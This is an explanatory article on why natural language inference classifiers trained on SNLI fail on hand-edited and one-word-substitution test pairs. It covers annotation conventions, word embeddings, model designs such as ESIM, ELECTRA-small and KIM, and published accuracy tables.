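# Why natural language inference models fail on hand-written examples with similar words and phrases

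## The inference task, the SNLI dataset and the models tested

In natural language inference (NLI), a person or a program assumes that one sentence, the premise, is true and picks one of three labels for a second sentence, the hypothesis. If the premise is "A woman is boiling an egg," the hypothesis "Someone is cooking" gets the label entailment, because it has to be true. "The woman is asleep" is a contradiction, because it has to be false. "The woman is making breakfast" is neutral, because she might be making lunch instead. Older papers call this task recognising textual entailment.

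Researchers use NLI to test how well programs handle meaning and as a component of other systems, such as those that check a claim against a document. Much of the work uses one dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 labelled pairs. Classifiers trained on SNLI reach almost 90% accuracy on its own test pairs but do much worse on pairs that people write to mislead them. Achard (2024), in *Teaching a Language Model to Distinguish Between Similar Details*, measured a fall from 89.2% to 62%. The training data may have gaps, the models may match words without combining them, or the tests may exaggerate the weakness.

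The three labels in NLI datasets record what ordinary readers conclude, which is a looser standard than logical entailment. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compares the NLI task with the textbook definition, in which premises entail a sentence only if their truth guarantees its truth. All five people who judged one SNLI pair agreed that "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport", although the males could be boys. Entailment also runs in one direction. In an example from *Focus On Facts* (2026), "A person in an orange shirt reaching up" entails "A person is reaching up". Swapping the two changes the label to neutral, since the shirt could be any colour.

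### How workers wrote SNLI

The older hand-labelled datasets from the textual entailment challenges held fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network. For a larger dataset, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, used photo captions from an earlier project as premises. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a caption without its photo and wrote three more captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave as examples, in that order, "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

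Workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label. This kept the three labels in balance, but the workers' writing habits also left clues to the label in the hypothesis alone. Researchers call these clues annotation artefacts. The hypotheses average about 8 words, against 14 for the premises. Bowman and colleagues set aside 10,000 pairs for development and 10,000 for testing, and left the rest for training.

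For about a tenth of the corpus, including every development and test pair, four more workers chose a label without knowing the author's. The official label was the one that at least three of the five people chose, and about 2% of the pairs had no such majority. Fleiss's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 being perfect. Agreement was weakest on neutral, at 0.60, compared with 0.72 on entailment and 0.77 on contradiction. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) attributes this to the neutral category itself, which combines unrelated sentences, hypotheses that add detail to the premise, and inferences that fail for reasons of context.

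These disagreements loosely limit how high a model can score. In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) estimated human accuracy on the SNLI test set at 87.7%, slightly below the score of Achard's classifier. A model that scores near 90% therefore has little room to improve on this test, but it doesn't necessarily handle sentences the way people do.

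The pairs are not trivial. Bowman (2016), in *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, tagged 100 random test pairs by hand and found that 47 needed everyday knowledge of the world, such as that a girl who makes a snow angel is playing in snow. In 28, a word in one sentence entailed or excluded a word in the other. But nearly all the sentences describe a single visible scene, and such captions rarely mention times or beliefs.

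### The same-event rule

"A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other only if they describe the same sinking. Bowman and colleagues used this pair to argue that the makers of a dataset have to decide in advance whether two sentences must describe the same event, and that either choice causes trouble. If the sentences may describe different events, only sweeping general claims can contradict each other. If they must describe the same event, then "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" absurdly contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today".

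SNLI takes the second option and assumes that both sentences describe the same event. This is workable for photo captions, because a worker who writes a false caption already has one scene in mind. Glockner and colleagues give the example of "The president visited Alabama" and "The president visited Mississippi". If both sentences describe the same visit, they contradict each other. The older datasets didn't make this assumption and would label the pair neutral, since a president can visit both states. A contradiction in SNLI is roughly a pair of sentences that could not caption the same photo, which is a much weaker condition than logical inconsistency. This matters for any hand-written test of contradictions, because an answer of "neutral" that is wrong under SNLI's convention can be sensible without it.

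Models learn the convention from their training data. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, collected 1,143 pairs of a claim and a sentence from Wikipedia, most of them about unrelated things, and labelled 905 neutral. T5-large, a pretrained language model that they trained further on SNLI alone, got only 22% of those neutral pairs right, and most of the pairs it labelled contradictions were not contradictions. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a large language model given eight worked examples instead of this further training, got 90% right. The comparison somewhat favours Gemini, because the pairs came from cases that another NLI classifier had already labelled entailment or contradiction, but 22% is still very low.

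### Words and sentences as lists of numbers

A neural network computes with numbers, so it needs a numerical representation of each word. One option is to give each word an index in a vocabulary, but as Mikolov and Corrado (2013) observed in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, an index doesn't show which words are similar. A word embedding captures similarity with a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, which a training program adjusts until it is good at predicting the words that occur nearby. Words that share many contexts end up with similar lists. It is not entirely clear why this works so well; *word2vec Explained* (2014) offers the shared-context account but calls it "very hand-wavy". This matters a good deal for NLI because words that exclude each other, such as "kitchen" and "bathroom", can share many contexts and so have similar embeddings.

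The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u_1v_1+u_2v_2+\dots}{\sqrt{u_1^2+u_2^2+\dots}\;\sqrt{v_1^2+v_2^2+\dots}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In an invented example with two numbers per embedding, dog = (3, 1), man = (1, 3), bites = (5, 2) and sees = (2, 5). The dot product of "dog" and "man" is 3×1 + 1×3 = 6, and the product of their lengths is √10 × √10 = 10, so their similarity is 6/10 = 0.6.

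The simplest way to represent a sentence is to average the embeddings of its words. "Dog bites man" becomes ((3+5+1)/3, (1+2+3)/3) = (3, 2). "Man bites dog" has the same three words, so its average is also (3, 2), and the similarity of the two sentences is 1 even though they disagree about who bit whom. Changing the verb does make a difference, since "dog sees man" averages to (2, 3) and has a similarity to "dog bites man" of 12/13, or about 0.92. A representation that keeps the words but drops their order is called a bag of words.

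Every model that Bowman and colleagues tried, including those that process words in order, got almost the same example wrong. They classified "A man wearing padded arm protection is being bitten by a German shepherd dog" as entailing "A man bit a dog". Bag-of-words models still do surprisingly well on SNLI as a whole. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) summed the word embeddings in each sentence and gave the two sums to a classifier, which scored 80.6%, against 86.7% for one of the strongest models of the time.

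Similarity on its own is a poor guide to the label. Cosine similarity is the same whichever sentence comes first, but entailment depends on their order. *Focus On Facts* reports that a simple classifier using general-purpose embeddings of the two sentences scored 71% on SNLI's three labels. The classifier scored 53% after the embeddings were trained further to match only when two texts state the same facts. Achard instead uses cosine similarity to find the SNLI pairs with the closest wording. He averages GloVe embeddings, a widely used ready-made set, and leaves out very common words.

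### Four kinds of model

**Sentence encoders** turn the premise into one fixed-size list of numbers and the hypothesis into another, each without using the other sentence. A small classifier then predicts the label using only these two lists. In the original SNLI experiments, the best encoder was an LSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word and updates a memory at each step. It scored 77.6%, only a little above the 75.3% that Bowman and colleagues got by adding up word embeddings.

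**Attention models** compare the sentences word by word instead. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) motivates its design with a long premise in which Bob is in his room during a thunderstorm and "cannot sleep". Matching "cannot sleep" with "awake" is enough to conclude that "Bob is awake". Decomposable Attention scores every word of the premise against every word of the hypothesis and pairs each word with a weighted mixture of its best matches in the other sentence. A small network compares each pairing, and the model adds up the results to predict a label. The basic version ignores word order and still reached 86.3% accuracy. It wrongly predicted that "A band playing with fans watching" entails "A band watches the fans play", but so did the three other models in the comparison, some of which use word order.

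Chen, Ling and colleagues (2016), in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference*, introduced ESIM, which uses word order, unlike Decomposable Attention. ESIM first runs an LSTM over each sentence in both directions, so the numbers representing each word depend on the words around it. It then aligns the words much as Decomposable Attention does and computes how each word differs from its match. A second LSTM combines these comparisons in sentence order before the final classifier. ESIM scored 88.0%.

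**Pretrained encoders** learn from ordinary text before they are trained on NLI data. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) learns mainly by filling in hidden words in text from books and Wikipedia, with 15% of the words hidden at a time. For NLI, it takes the premise and hypothesis as one sequence with a separator between them, so every word can affect the representation of every other from the first layer on. The representation of a special marker at the front serves as a summary of the pair, and a new output layer turns this into a label. Fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples) then adjusts the whole network.

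ELECTRA keeps this general design but changes the training task. A small helper network replaces some words with plausible alternatives, and the main network classifies each word as original or replaced. ELECTRA therefore learns from every word, whereas BERT learns only from the hidden ones. Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) found in *ELECTRA* that the gain was largest for small models. ELECTRA-small has 14 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, against 110 million for the smaller of the two main BERT models. Achard fine-tuned ELECTRA-small on SNLI, so his result is for a rather small network that takes little compute to train. The highest published result listed on the Stanford NLP Group's page, *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, is 93.1%, from a much larger pretrained encoder.

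**Prompted large language models** need no training on SNLI. The user describes the task in a prompt, and the model writes the label. The prompt partly replaces the training data in showing the model what the labels mean, and its wording varies. A prompt in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) defines entailment as a hypothesis that is "most likely true given the premise", whereas SNLI's workers had to write something definitely true. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) offers only two answers, "entailment" and "other", and tries prompts with and without worked examples. None of these prompts mentions the same-event rule, so a model that answers "neutral" to the Alabama pair may be following its instructions.

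### Adversarial test sets

An adversarial test set contains examples designed to exploit a weakness in a model while remaining easy for people. For NLI, the builder usually edits an existing sentence pair, and it matters a lot whether the edit changes the correct label.

Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018), in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, swapped a word in the premise with one in the hypothesis, which preserved the label in some pairs and changed it in others. "A soccer game occurring at sunset" contradicts "A basketball game is occurring at sunrise", and it still does if "sunset" and "sunrise" change places. In another pair, a premise about a girl hugging her brother on a footbridge entails that a pair of siblings are on a bridge. Swapping "footbridge" and "bridge" changes the label to neutral, because not every bridge is a footbridge.

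The two kinds of edit reveal opposite faults. A model that repeats its old answer after the edit will be right about the sunset and wrong about the footbridge. A model that changes its answer too easily, say because the edit gave the two sentences more words in common, will fail when the label should stay the same. Achard took contradictions from SNLI and rewrote them so that the sentences looked more alike but still contradicted each other. He did this by hand because no automatic method can guarantee in general that an edited pair keeps its label. So wherever the classifier got the original pair right and the edited one wrong, it changed its answer although the correct answer had not changed.

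## A hand-written test of 100 contradictions

Achard trained his classifier with code from a 2023 course on natural language processing at the University of Texas at Austin. In *Project 3*, a UT Austin assignment that uses this code, students train ELECTRA-small on SNLI, find a flaw in what the network has learned and try to repair it. Achard's paper follows much the same plan. Others at the university trained the same network on the same data, so several results can be compared with his.

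Achard trained the network for three epochs, or three passes through the training data, which is the default in the code on GitHub. His classifier got 89.2% of SNLI's test pairs right, an ordinary score for this network. Bhullar (2023), in *Augmenting NLP data to counter Annotation Artifacts for NLI Tasks*, got 89% with the same code, and Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, got 88.98% on SNLI's development pairs.

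His test contains only contradictions, so accuracy on ordinary contradictions is a fairer baseline than the overall 89.2%. Bhullar's model got 90% of them right, and Verma and Agarwal's got 91.06%. Both models got only about 86% of neutral pairs right, which lowers their overall accuracy.

### How Achard wrote the examples

Achard first changed sentences by hand, looking for edits that made the model answer incorrectly without affecting the correct label, and sorted the successful ones into types. He used only contradictions to get more consistent results, and noted that entailment and neutral pairs may have similar but distinct problems. He then drew random contradictions from the SNLI test set and edited 100 of them in the same ways, this time without checking the model's answers.

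Because he wrote all 100 examples before running the model on them, the score measures how often edits of these types fool the model. If he had kept only the edits that fooled it, its accuracy would have been 0% by construction. He chose these types because they had fooled the model before, so the score doesn't estimate how often the model fails on everyday sentences that contain a negation or a wish.

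The model labelled 62 of the 100 pairs as contradictions and mislabelled the other 38, some as entailment and some as neutral. This network gets about 91% of ordinary contradictions right. Achard drew the original pairs at random, so the model probably misclassified about nine of them before he edited them, though the paper gives no score for the originals. Even if all nine stayed wrong after the edit, about 29 errors would be new. Fine-tuning on 100 more edited contradictions, mixed with ordinary pairs, later raised the score from 62% to 75%.

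The entailment errors are more surprising than the neutral ones. On unedited contradictions, Verma and Agarwal's model answered neutral 7.63% of the time and entailment only 1.31% of the time. Yet for all three edited pairs that Achard prints in his paper, the answer changed from contradiction to entailment, the opposite label.

The content of Achard's edits probably matters, because accuracy on contradictions seems hard to lower with a single added word. When Verma and Agarwal put a randomly chosen word in front of the hypothesis, accuracy on contradictions stayed at 91.57%. When they used words that a search program had picked to mislead ESIM, such as "joyously", it fell to 83.63%, still far above 62%. The same kind of attack had a much larger effect on entailment pairs, lowering accuracy from 90% to 26%.

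Other edits have also lowered ELECTRA-small's accuracy, though by less. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Using Contrast Sets* (2024), accuracy fell from 89.9% to 72.5% when synonyms replaced some of the verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the hypotheses. *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding* (2025) reports 75% on another set of edited pairs. These figures are only roughly comparable with Achard's, because the edits and sentence pairs differ.

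### Three kinds of edit

Achard thinks his edits work because they give the two sentences more words and ideas in common, so the model fails to detect the contradiction. He describes three ways of doing this and gives one example of each. He doesn't report how many of the 100 pairs used each kind of edit, or the model's accuracy on each kind, so his argument rests mostly on the examples.

Measuring word overlap is a simple way to check his explanation. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) defines overlap as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. For Achard's examples, it makes sense to count only content words, leaving out words such as "a", "is" and "their", and to treat "swim" and "swims" as the same word. Such choices can change the measured overlap. In one of Bhullar's worked examples, "The man is painting the street" shares only one word in five with a premise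 that mentions both a man and a street, apparently because his program kept the full stop attached to "street".

The model correctly labelled the premise "A skateboarder skates in the pool" and the hypothesis "A skate swims in the pool" as a contradiction. When Achard added the hypothesis's verb to the premise in negated form, making it "A skateboarder skates in the pool and doesn't swim", the model switched to entailment. The original premise contained two of the hypothesis's three content words ("skate", "swims" and "pool"), and the new premise contains all three.

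The edit makes the pair easier for a person, because the premise now states what the reader previously had to infer, that someone skating in a pool isn't swimming (assuming that "a skate" means the skateboarder and not the fish). A crude association between "not" and contradiction also would not produce this error, since 58% of the SNLI pairs with a negation are contradictions, according to *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2018).

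SNLI's captions describe visible scenes, so Achard expected the model to have trouble with abstract details such as wishes, dreams, thoughts, and times before or after the scene. He started with the premise "Two men workers doing their job with their supervisor" and the hypothesis "Two men are taking their lunch break", which the model correctly labelled a contradiction. He then added "but want to eat lunch" to the premise and "with their supervisor" to the hypothesis. The model labelled the new pair an entailment, although the men in the premise are still working and only want to eat lunch.

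The hypothesis originally shared 2 of its 5 content words with the premise ("two" and "men"). After the edit it shares 4 of 6, because "lunch" and "supervisor" now match as well. But Achard changed both sentences at once, so we can't tell from this example whether the wish caused the error. Adding only the wish would have made the overlap 3 of 5, and adding only the supervisor would have made it 3 of 6. The model's answers to these two intermediate pairs would have helped separate the effect of an unfamiliar idea from the effect of repeated words.

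The model correctly labelled "A worker is working outside of a restaurant" and "A worker is working in a restaurant" as a contradiction. When Achard replaced "outside" with "on top", the model labelled the pair as entailment. He adds that similar changes with "near", "above" and "below" often cause errors too.

Word overlap can't explain this error, because the edit didn't change it. The content words of the hypothesis, "worker", "working" and "restaurant", are in the premise both before and after the edit, and "in" is the only word of the hypothesis missing from both premises. The model recognized the contradiction before the edit, despite the same overlap. The edit changed how the premise's expression of place relates to "in". "Outside" is a familiar opposite of "in", but a reader has to know something about buildings to see that a worker on top of a restaurant isn't in it. Perhaps the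 model had learned the familiar opposition and little else about prepositions.

### The similarity of whole sentences

Counting identical words misses synonyms, so Achard used word embeddings to look for a more general pattern in SNLI itself. He averaged the GloVe embeddings of the words in each premise and each hypothesis, leaving out stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), and measured the cosine similarity between the two averages.

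A simplified version shows how this measure responds to his edits. Suppose that every word embedding has length 1 and that the embeddings of any two different words are at right angles. If the premise has $m$ different content words, the hypothesis has $n$, and they share $s$, then

$$\cos = \frac{s}{\sqrt{mn}}$$

This is because the dot product of the two averages is $s/(mn)$ and their lengths are $1/\sqrt{m}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$. In the lunch example, the original premise has five content words ("two", "men", "workers", "job" and "supervisor"), the hypothesis also has five, and they share two, so the cosine is 2/√25 = 0.40. The edited sentences have eight and six content words and share four, so their cosine is 4/√48, or about 0.58.

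| Edit | Shared content words before | Shared content words after | Simplified cosine before | Simplified cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated phrase (skateboarder) | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Abstract detail (lunch) | 2 of 5 | 4 of 6 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Changed preposition (restaurant) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Real embeddings of different words are usually somewhat similar, so the GloVe values for these pairs would probably be higher. Still, the table is hard to reconcile with Achard's explanation, because the edited lunch pair is less similar than the original restaurant pair, but the model got the lunch pair wrong and the restaurant pair right. Even in these three examples, no cut-off on either measure separates the model's correct answers from its errors.

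Removing stop words creates another problem, because some of them decide the label. Achard doesn't say which list of stop words he used, and lists differ widely. Nothman, Qin and Yurchak (2018) compared 52 English lists in *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages*. The lists ranged from 24 to 988 words, and of the 2,066 different words on them, only 64 were on more than 80% of the lists.

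The tutorial *Stop words with NLTK* prints the stop word list from NLTK, a widely used toolkit for processing text. The list includes "in", "on", "above" and "below", but not "outside", "top" or "near". Removing the listed words reduces both "A worker is working below a restaurant" and "A worker is working in a restaurant" to "worker", "working" and "restaurant", so their cosine similarity is exactly 1 even though they contradict each other.

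Negation has the same problem. Most of the 52 lists that Nothman and colleagues examined contain "not", and most contain "doesn't". If a program removes "doesn't" as a stop word, "doesn't swim" contributes only "swim" to the average, as if the skateboarder were swimming. Some programs first split "doesn't" into "does" and "n't", and these would usually keep "n't", because only one of the lists contains it.

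### How much of the fall similarity explains

Achard plotted the similarity scores of the sentence pairs that the model got right and of those it got wrong, as percentages of each group. The pairs it got wrong tended to have higher scores. For every threshold above 0.8, a larger share of them than of the pairs it got right scored at or above the threshold. He concludes that sentences with more words or synonyms in common are harder for the model.

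This inference is right about the direction of the effect, but the effect could be small because there are far more right answers than wrong ones. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 contradictions right, and 30% of the wrong answers have a similarity above 0.8, compared with 20% of the right answers, then 30 wrong answers and 180 right ones are above 0.8. Accuracy there is 180/210, or about 86%. That is only about four points below the overall 90%, even though wrong answers are one and a half times as likely as right ones to be above 0.8. For accuracy there to fall to 62%, they would have to be about 5.5 times as likely.

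Achard's model was right on 91.2% of the unedited contradictions in the test set with a similarity of 0.8 or more. Verma and Agarwal's model was right on 91.06% of contradictions across all levels of similarity. Two training runs can easily differ by a point or so, and Achard's model may have done a little better on the less similar contradictions, but there is no sign that the similar ones are much harder. If the edits worked only by raising similarity past 0.8, the model should have got about 91 of the 100 edited pairs right.

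The pattern in the graphs may have a different cause. Achard describes the analysis as covering the entire test set, which includes all three labels. Dasgupta and colleagues ranked SNLI's pairs by word overlap and found that 40.7% of the top 1,000 were neutral and only 8.5% were contradictions. ELECTRA-small also makes the most mistakes on neutral pairs. If the graphs include all three labels, wrong answers could have higher similarity partly because more of them are neutral pairs, even if similarity doesn't make any individual contradiction harder to classify.

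Similarity may still have an effect. The 91.2% is an average over everything from 0.8 upwards, and it could hide a steep fall close to 1. Dasgupta and colleagues found that contradictions become rarer as overlap rises, from a third of all pairs to 24.8% of the top 10,000 and 8.5% of the top 1,000, so the average may include few extreme cases. Achard doesn't give accuracy at higher thresholds or the similarity of his edited pairs, and either would help.

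How similar a pair with a cosine of 0.8 is also depends on the embeddings used. With the general-purpose sentence embeddings in *Focus On Facts*, SNLI's contradiction pairs have an average cosine of 0.30, and its entailment pairs average 0.52. After further training of those embeddings, the averages for the same pairs rise to 0.80 and 0.89. A pair that counts as highly similar with one set of embeddings may therefore be ordinary with another.

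There is better evidence that shared words affect ELECTRA-small when the correct label is entailment. Bhullar's model got 95.1% of the 1,000 entailment pairs with the most word overlap right, and 86.2% of the 1,000 with the least. He also added "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis, which doesn't change the meaning but introduces words that the premise lacks. Accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 90% to 7%, while the model still got 93% of contradictions right.

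Achard's additions to the lunch pair are roughly the reverse of this. They give the two sentences more words in common, and the model moved towards entailment. The comparison is only suggestive, because "false" and "not" may have pushed Bhullar's model away from entailment by themselves. I expect that repeated words contributed to the lunch error and perhaps to the skateboarder error, but they can't explain the restaurant error.

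Similarity between the words that clash may matter more than similarity between whole sentences. When Glockner and colleagues grouped contradictions by the cosine similarity of the two clashing words, the accuracy of Decomposable Attention fell from 46.2% for cosines between 0.5 and 0.6 to 20.2% for cosines above 0.9. In the restaurant pair, "on top of" clashes with "in", but an average over the whole sentence mostly reflects the words for the worker and the restaurant.

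## The view that the training data leave gaps

The restaurant error may arise because SNLI contains many contradictions between "outside" and "in" but hardly any between "on top of" and "in". Training adjusts a classifier's numbers to reduce its errors on the training pairs. If the classifier can label those pairs correctly without distinguishing two expressions, training doesn't push it to distinguish them. On this view, whether a model trained on SNLI handles a distinction correctly depends on whether the training pairs required it and supplied plenty of examples.

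"A lady standing in a wheat field" and "A person standing in a corn field" contradict each other under the same-event rule. Chen, Ling and colleagues (2017) point out in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge* that a model will struggle to recognize this contradiction if its training data never pair "wheat" with "corn". It then has to rely on the two words' embeddings, which are probably similar. ESIM labelled a nearly identical pair from SNLI's test set as entailment.

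Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, turn this idea into a condition on tests. If the training data don't contain enough to learn from, a model may fail a test because of a limit in the data that no model could overcome. They define "enough" with a deliberately simple learner, which splits a task into steps and memorises the result of each step for every input it sees. The training data are fair if this learner then gets everything right. To judge sentences of the form "if A then B", for example, it has to see all four combinations of true and false for A and B, but not every sentence that could take the place of A.

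This condition is hard to meet for single words. One step in NLI is to work out how a word in the premise relates to a word in the hypothesis, and a learner that only memorises would have to see every such pair in training. By this standard, it is unfair to test a model trained only on SNLI on how "wheat" relates to "corn".

### One-word substitutions

Glockner and colleagues tested word knowledge directly, with 8,193 new sentence pairs. They took premises from SNLI's training set and made each hypothesis by changing one word of the premise, or occasionally a short phrase. A synonym or a more general term gives an entailment, as when "A little girl is very sad" becomes "A little girl is very unhappy". A term that excludes the original gives a contradiction, as when the saxophone a man is holding becomes an electric guitar.

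Most of the replacement words came from websites for learners of English, in categories such as colours, drinks and rooms. Glockner and colleagues added antonyms from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, but kept only those whose embeddings were fairly similar. They paired countries that are neighbours, such as Japan and China, or that have cultural ties, such as Argentina and Spain. These choices probably made the test harder for models that rely on embeddings. A program then discarded hypotheses in which the new word formed a very rare two-word phrase, since replacing "Jordan" with "Syria" makes no sense in a sentence about Michael Jordan.

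The models had seen every replacement word in SNLI's training data, though not necessarily in the same combinations. The words' frequencies there range from 1 for "Portugal" to 248,051 for "man", with a median of about 150.

Three crowd workers checked each pair. They judged whether the two sentences described the same event, whether the hypothesis added information, and whether it was incorrect or ungrammatical. One complaint about the grammar was enough to remove a pair. If most workers thought the events differed, the label was contradiction. Otherwise it was neutral if the hypothesis added information and entailment if it didn't. Glockner and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's own test set, so the new pairs are easier for people.

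The set has 7,164 contradictions but only 982 entailments and 47 neutral pairs. A program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%, more than any model in the study. Glockner and colleagues therefore advise against using the set for training or as a main benchmark. The comparisons between models and between categories are more informative than the overall scores.

Decomposable Attention fell from 84.7% on SNLI to 51.9% on the new pairs, and ESIM fell from 87.9% to 65.6%. A sentence encoder with stacked LSTM layers fell from 86.0% to 62.2%. KIM, a version of ESIM that also uses WordNet, fell only from 88.6% to 83.5%. These scores date from 2018. Apart from KIM, the models used only SNLI and pretrained word embeddings, so the results don't show how a current language model would do.

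If gaps in SNLI cause the errors, more varied training data should help. Adding MultiNLI, which Williams and colleagues collected from sources such as fiction, letters and telephone calls, raised Decomposable Attention from 51.9% to 65.8% and ESIM from 65.6% to 74.9%, although ESIM's score on SNLI fell slightly. Adding SciTail, a set of about 27,000 pairs from science exams, made little difference, raising ESIM to 67.7% and lowering Decomposable Attention to 49.0%. SciTail is much smaller and has only two labels, entailment and neutral, so a model can't learn from it which words contradict each other.

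### Similar words and rare word pairs

Glockner and colleagues looked for patterns in the errors on contradictions. Decomposable Attention's accuracy falls steadily as the clashing words become more similar.

| Cosine similarity of the clashing words | Accuracy of Decomposable Attention |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 46.2% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 42.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 37.5% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 29.7% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 20.2% |

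When Decomposable Attention compares two matched words with almost the same embedding, the result is nearly the same as comparing a word with itself, which usually indicates entailment. The model also keeps its embeddings fixed during training, so even a training pair that contrasts two countries can't move the embeddings of their names apart.

ESIM adjusts its word embeddings during training. For each pair of incompatible words, Glockner and colleagues counted the training examples labeled as contradictions that had the first word in the premise and the second in the hypothesis, and compared that count with ESIM's accuracy.

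| Training contradictions with the same two words | 0 | 1–4 | 5–9 | 10–49 | 50–99 | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of ESIM | 40.2% | 70.6% | 91.4% | 92.1% | 97.5% | 98.5% |

This is the best evidence for the view that gaps cause the errors. ESIM did badly on word pairs that it had never seen in a contradiction, but accuracy was above 90% for those it had seen in as few as five, out of roughly 183,000 training contradictions. Unseen pairs must also have been common in the test. ESIM got about 61% right across all the categories other than synonyms, and for the table to fit that figure, somewhere between 30% and 64% of the pairs must have had a count of zero. (This is a rough estimate, because the table leaves out replacements of more than one word.)

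The table shows only a correlation, and frequent word pairs could be easy for other reasons. For example, common words tend to have better embeddings, and the frequent pairs may come mostly from a few easy categories. Adding training examples of selected word pairs and retraining ESIM would have been a stronger test.

### Colours, ordinals and countries

The scores by category largely fit this view. ESIM got 96.1% of the colour pairs right but only 21.0% of the ordinals, words such as "fifth" and "16th". Photo captions often mention colours, and changing a colour is an easy way to write a false caption. Captions rarely mention ordinals. Glockner and colleagues think that similar embeddings also contribute to the low scores on ordinals and countries, but the category scores don't show how much is due to embeddings and how much to rare word pairs.

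Talman, Yli-Jyrä and Tiedemann (2018), in *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders*, ran two more models, both sentence encoders, on the set. InferSent reads each sentence in both directions with an LSTM, and HBMP does this three times, going back to the original words each time. The last column below is for a program that looks up only the two clashing words in WordNet.

| Category | Pairs | Decomposable Attention | ESIM | InferSent | HBMP | KIM | WordNet lookup |
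|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 699 | 85.0% | 96.1% | 90.6% | 90.4% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Countries | 613 | 15.2% | 25.4% | 77.2% | 81.2% | 70.8% | 100.0% |
| Ordinals | 663 | 2.1% | 21.0% | 7.4% | 4.5% | 56.6% | 40.7% |
| Planets | 60 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 75.0% | 45.0% | 5.0% | 100.0% |
| Synonyms | 894 | 97.5% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 84.5% | 92.1% | 70.5% |
| All 14 categories | 8,193 | 51.9% | 65.6% | 65.6% | 65.1% | 83.5% | 85.8% |

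The results on ordinals fit the view well, since no model that learned only from SNLI got more than 21.0% of them right. But a gap in the data can't explain why accuracy on countries ranges from 15.2% to 81.2% across Decomposable Attention, ESIM, InferSent and HBMP, which all learned from the same SNLI pairs.

The model's design seems to matter here. The stacked encoder got 66.2% of the countries right, so all three sentence encoders did far better than the two models that align words. Aligning words by similarity may make "Mexico" and "Peru" look like a good match, but five models are too few to be sure.

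The high scores on synonyms are probably misleading. Each hypothesis repeats almost the whole premise, and Glockner and colleagues suspect that the models answered "entailment" because of the repeated words, without recognising the synonyms. Relying on repeated words would also produce wrong answers on contradictions, where the two sentences share just as many words.

### Supplying the missing word knowledge

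If a model fails because it lacks knowledge about words, then giving it that knowledge should repair it. KIM, which Chen and colleagues built by extending ESIM, comes close to a direct test of this. For each pair of a premise word and a hypothesis word, it receives five numbers from WordNet:

- 1 if the words are synonyms, otherwise 0
- 1 if they are antonyms, otherwise 0
- 1 − n/8 if the second word is a more general term n steps above the first, so "dog" and "canid" get 0.875
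- the same score for the opposite direction
- 1 if both words fall directly under the same general term without being synonyms, as "wheat" and "corn" do under "cereal"

KIM uses these numbers at three points. When it aligns the sentences, it scores premise word $i$ against hypothesis word $j$ as

$$e_{ij}=a_i\cdot b_j+\lambda\,\mathbb{1}(r_{ij}\neq 0)$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the lists of numbers that represent the two words in context, and $r_{ij}$ is the list of five WordNet numbers. The last term adds a bonus of $\lambda$ if WordNet records any of the five relations between the words, which makes KIM more likely to align "wheat" with "corn". When KIM compares the aligned words, it also uses the five numbers, which indicate which relation holds. When it combines the comparisons to predict a label, it uses the WordNet numbers to weight each word.

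KIM scored only slightly higher than ESIM on SNLI (88.6% against 88.0%) but much higher on the Glockner set (83.5% against 65.6%). It beat ESIM in 13 of the 14 categories and did worse only on synonyms. It still got 92.1% of the synonyms right, so its gains didn't come simply from answering "contradiction" more often. The small gain on SNLI suggests that the SNLI test set rarely requires word knowledge beyond what the training pairs supply.

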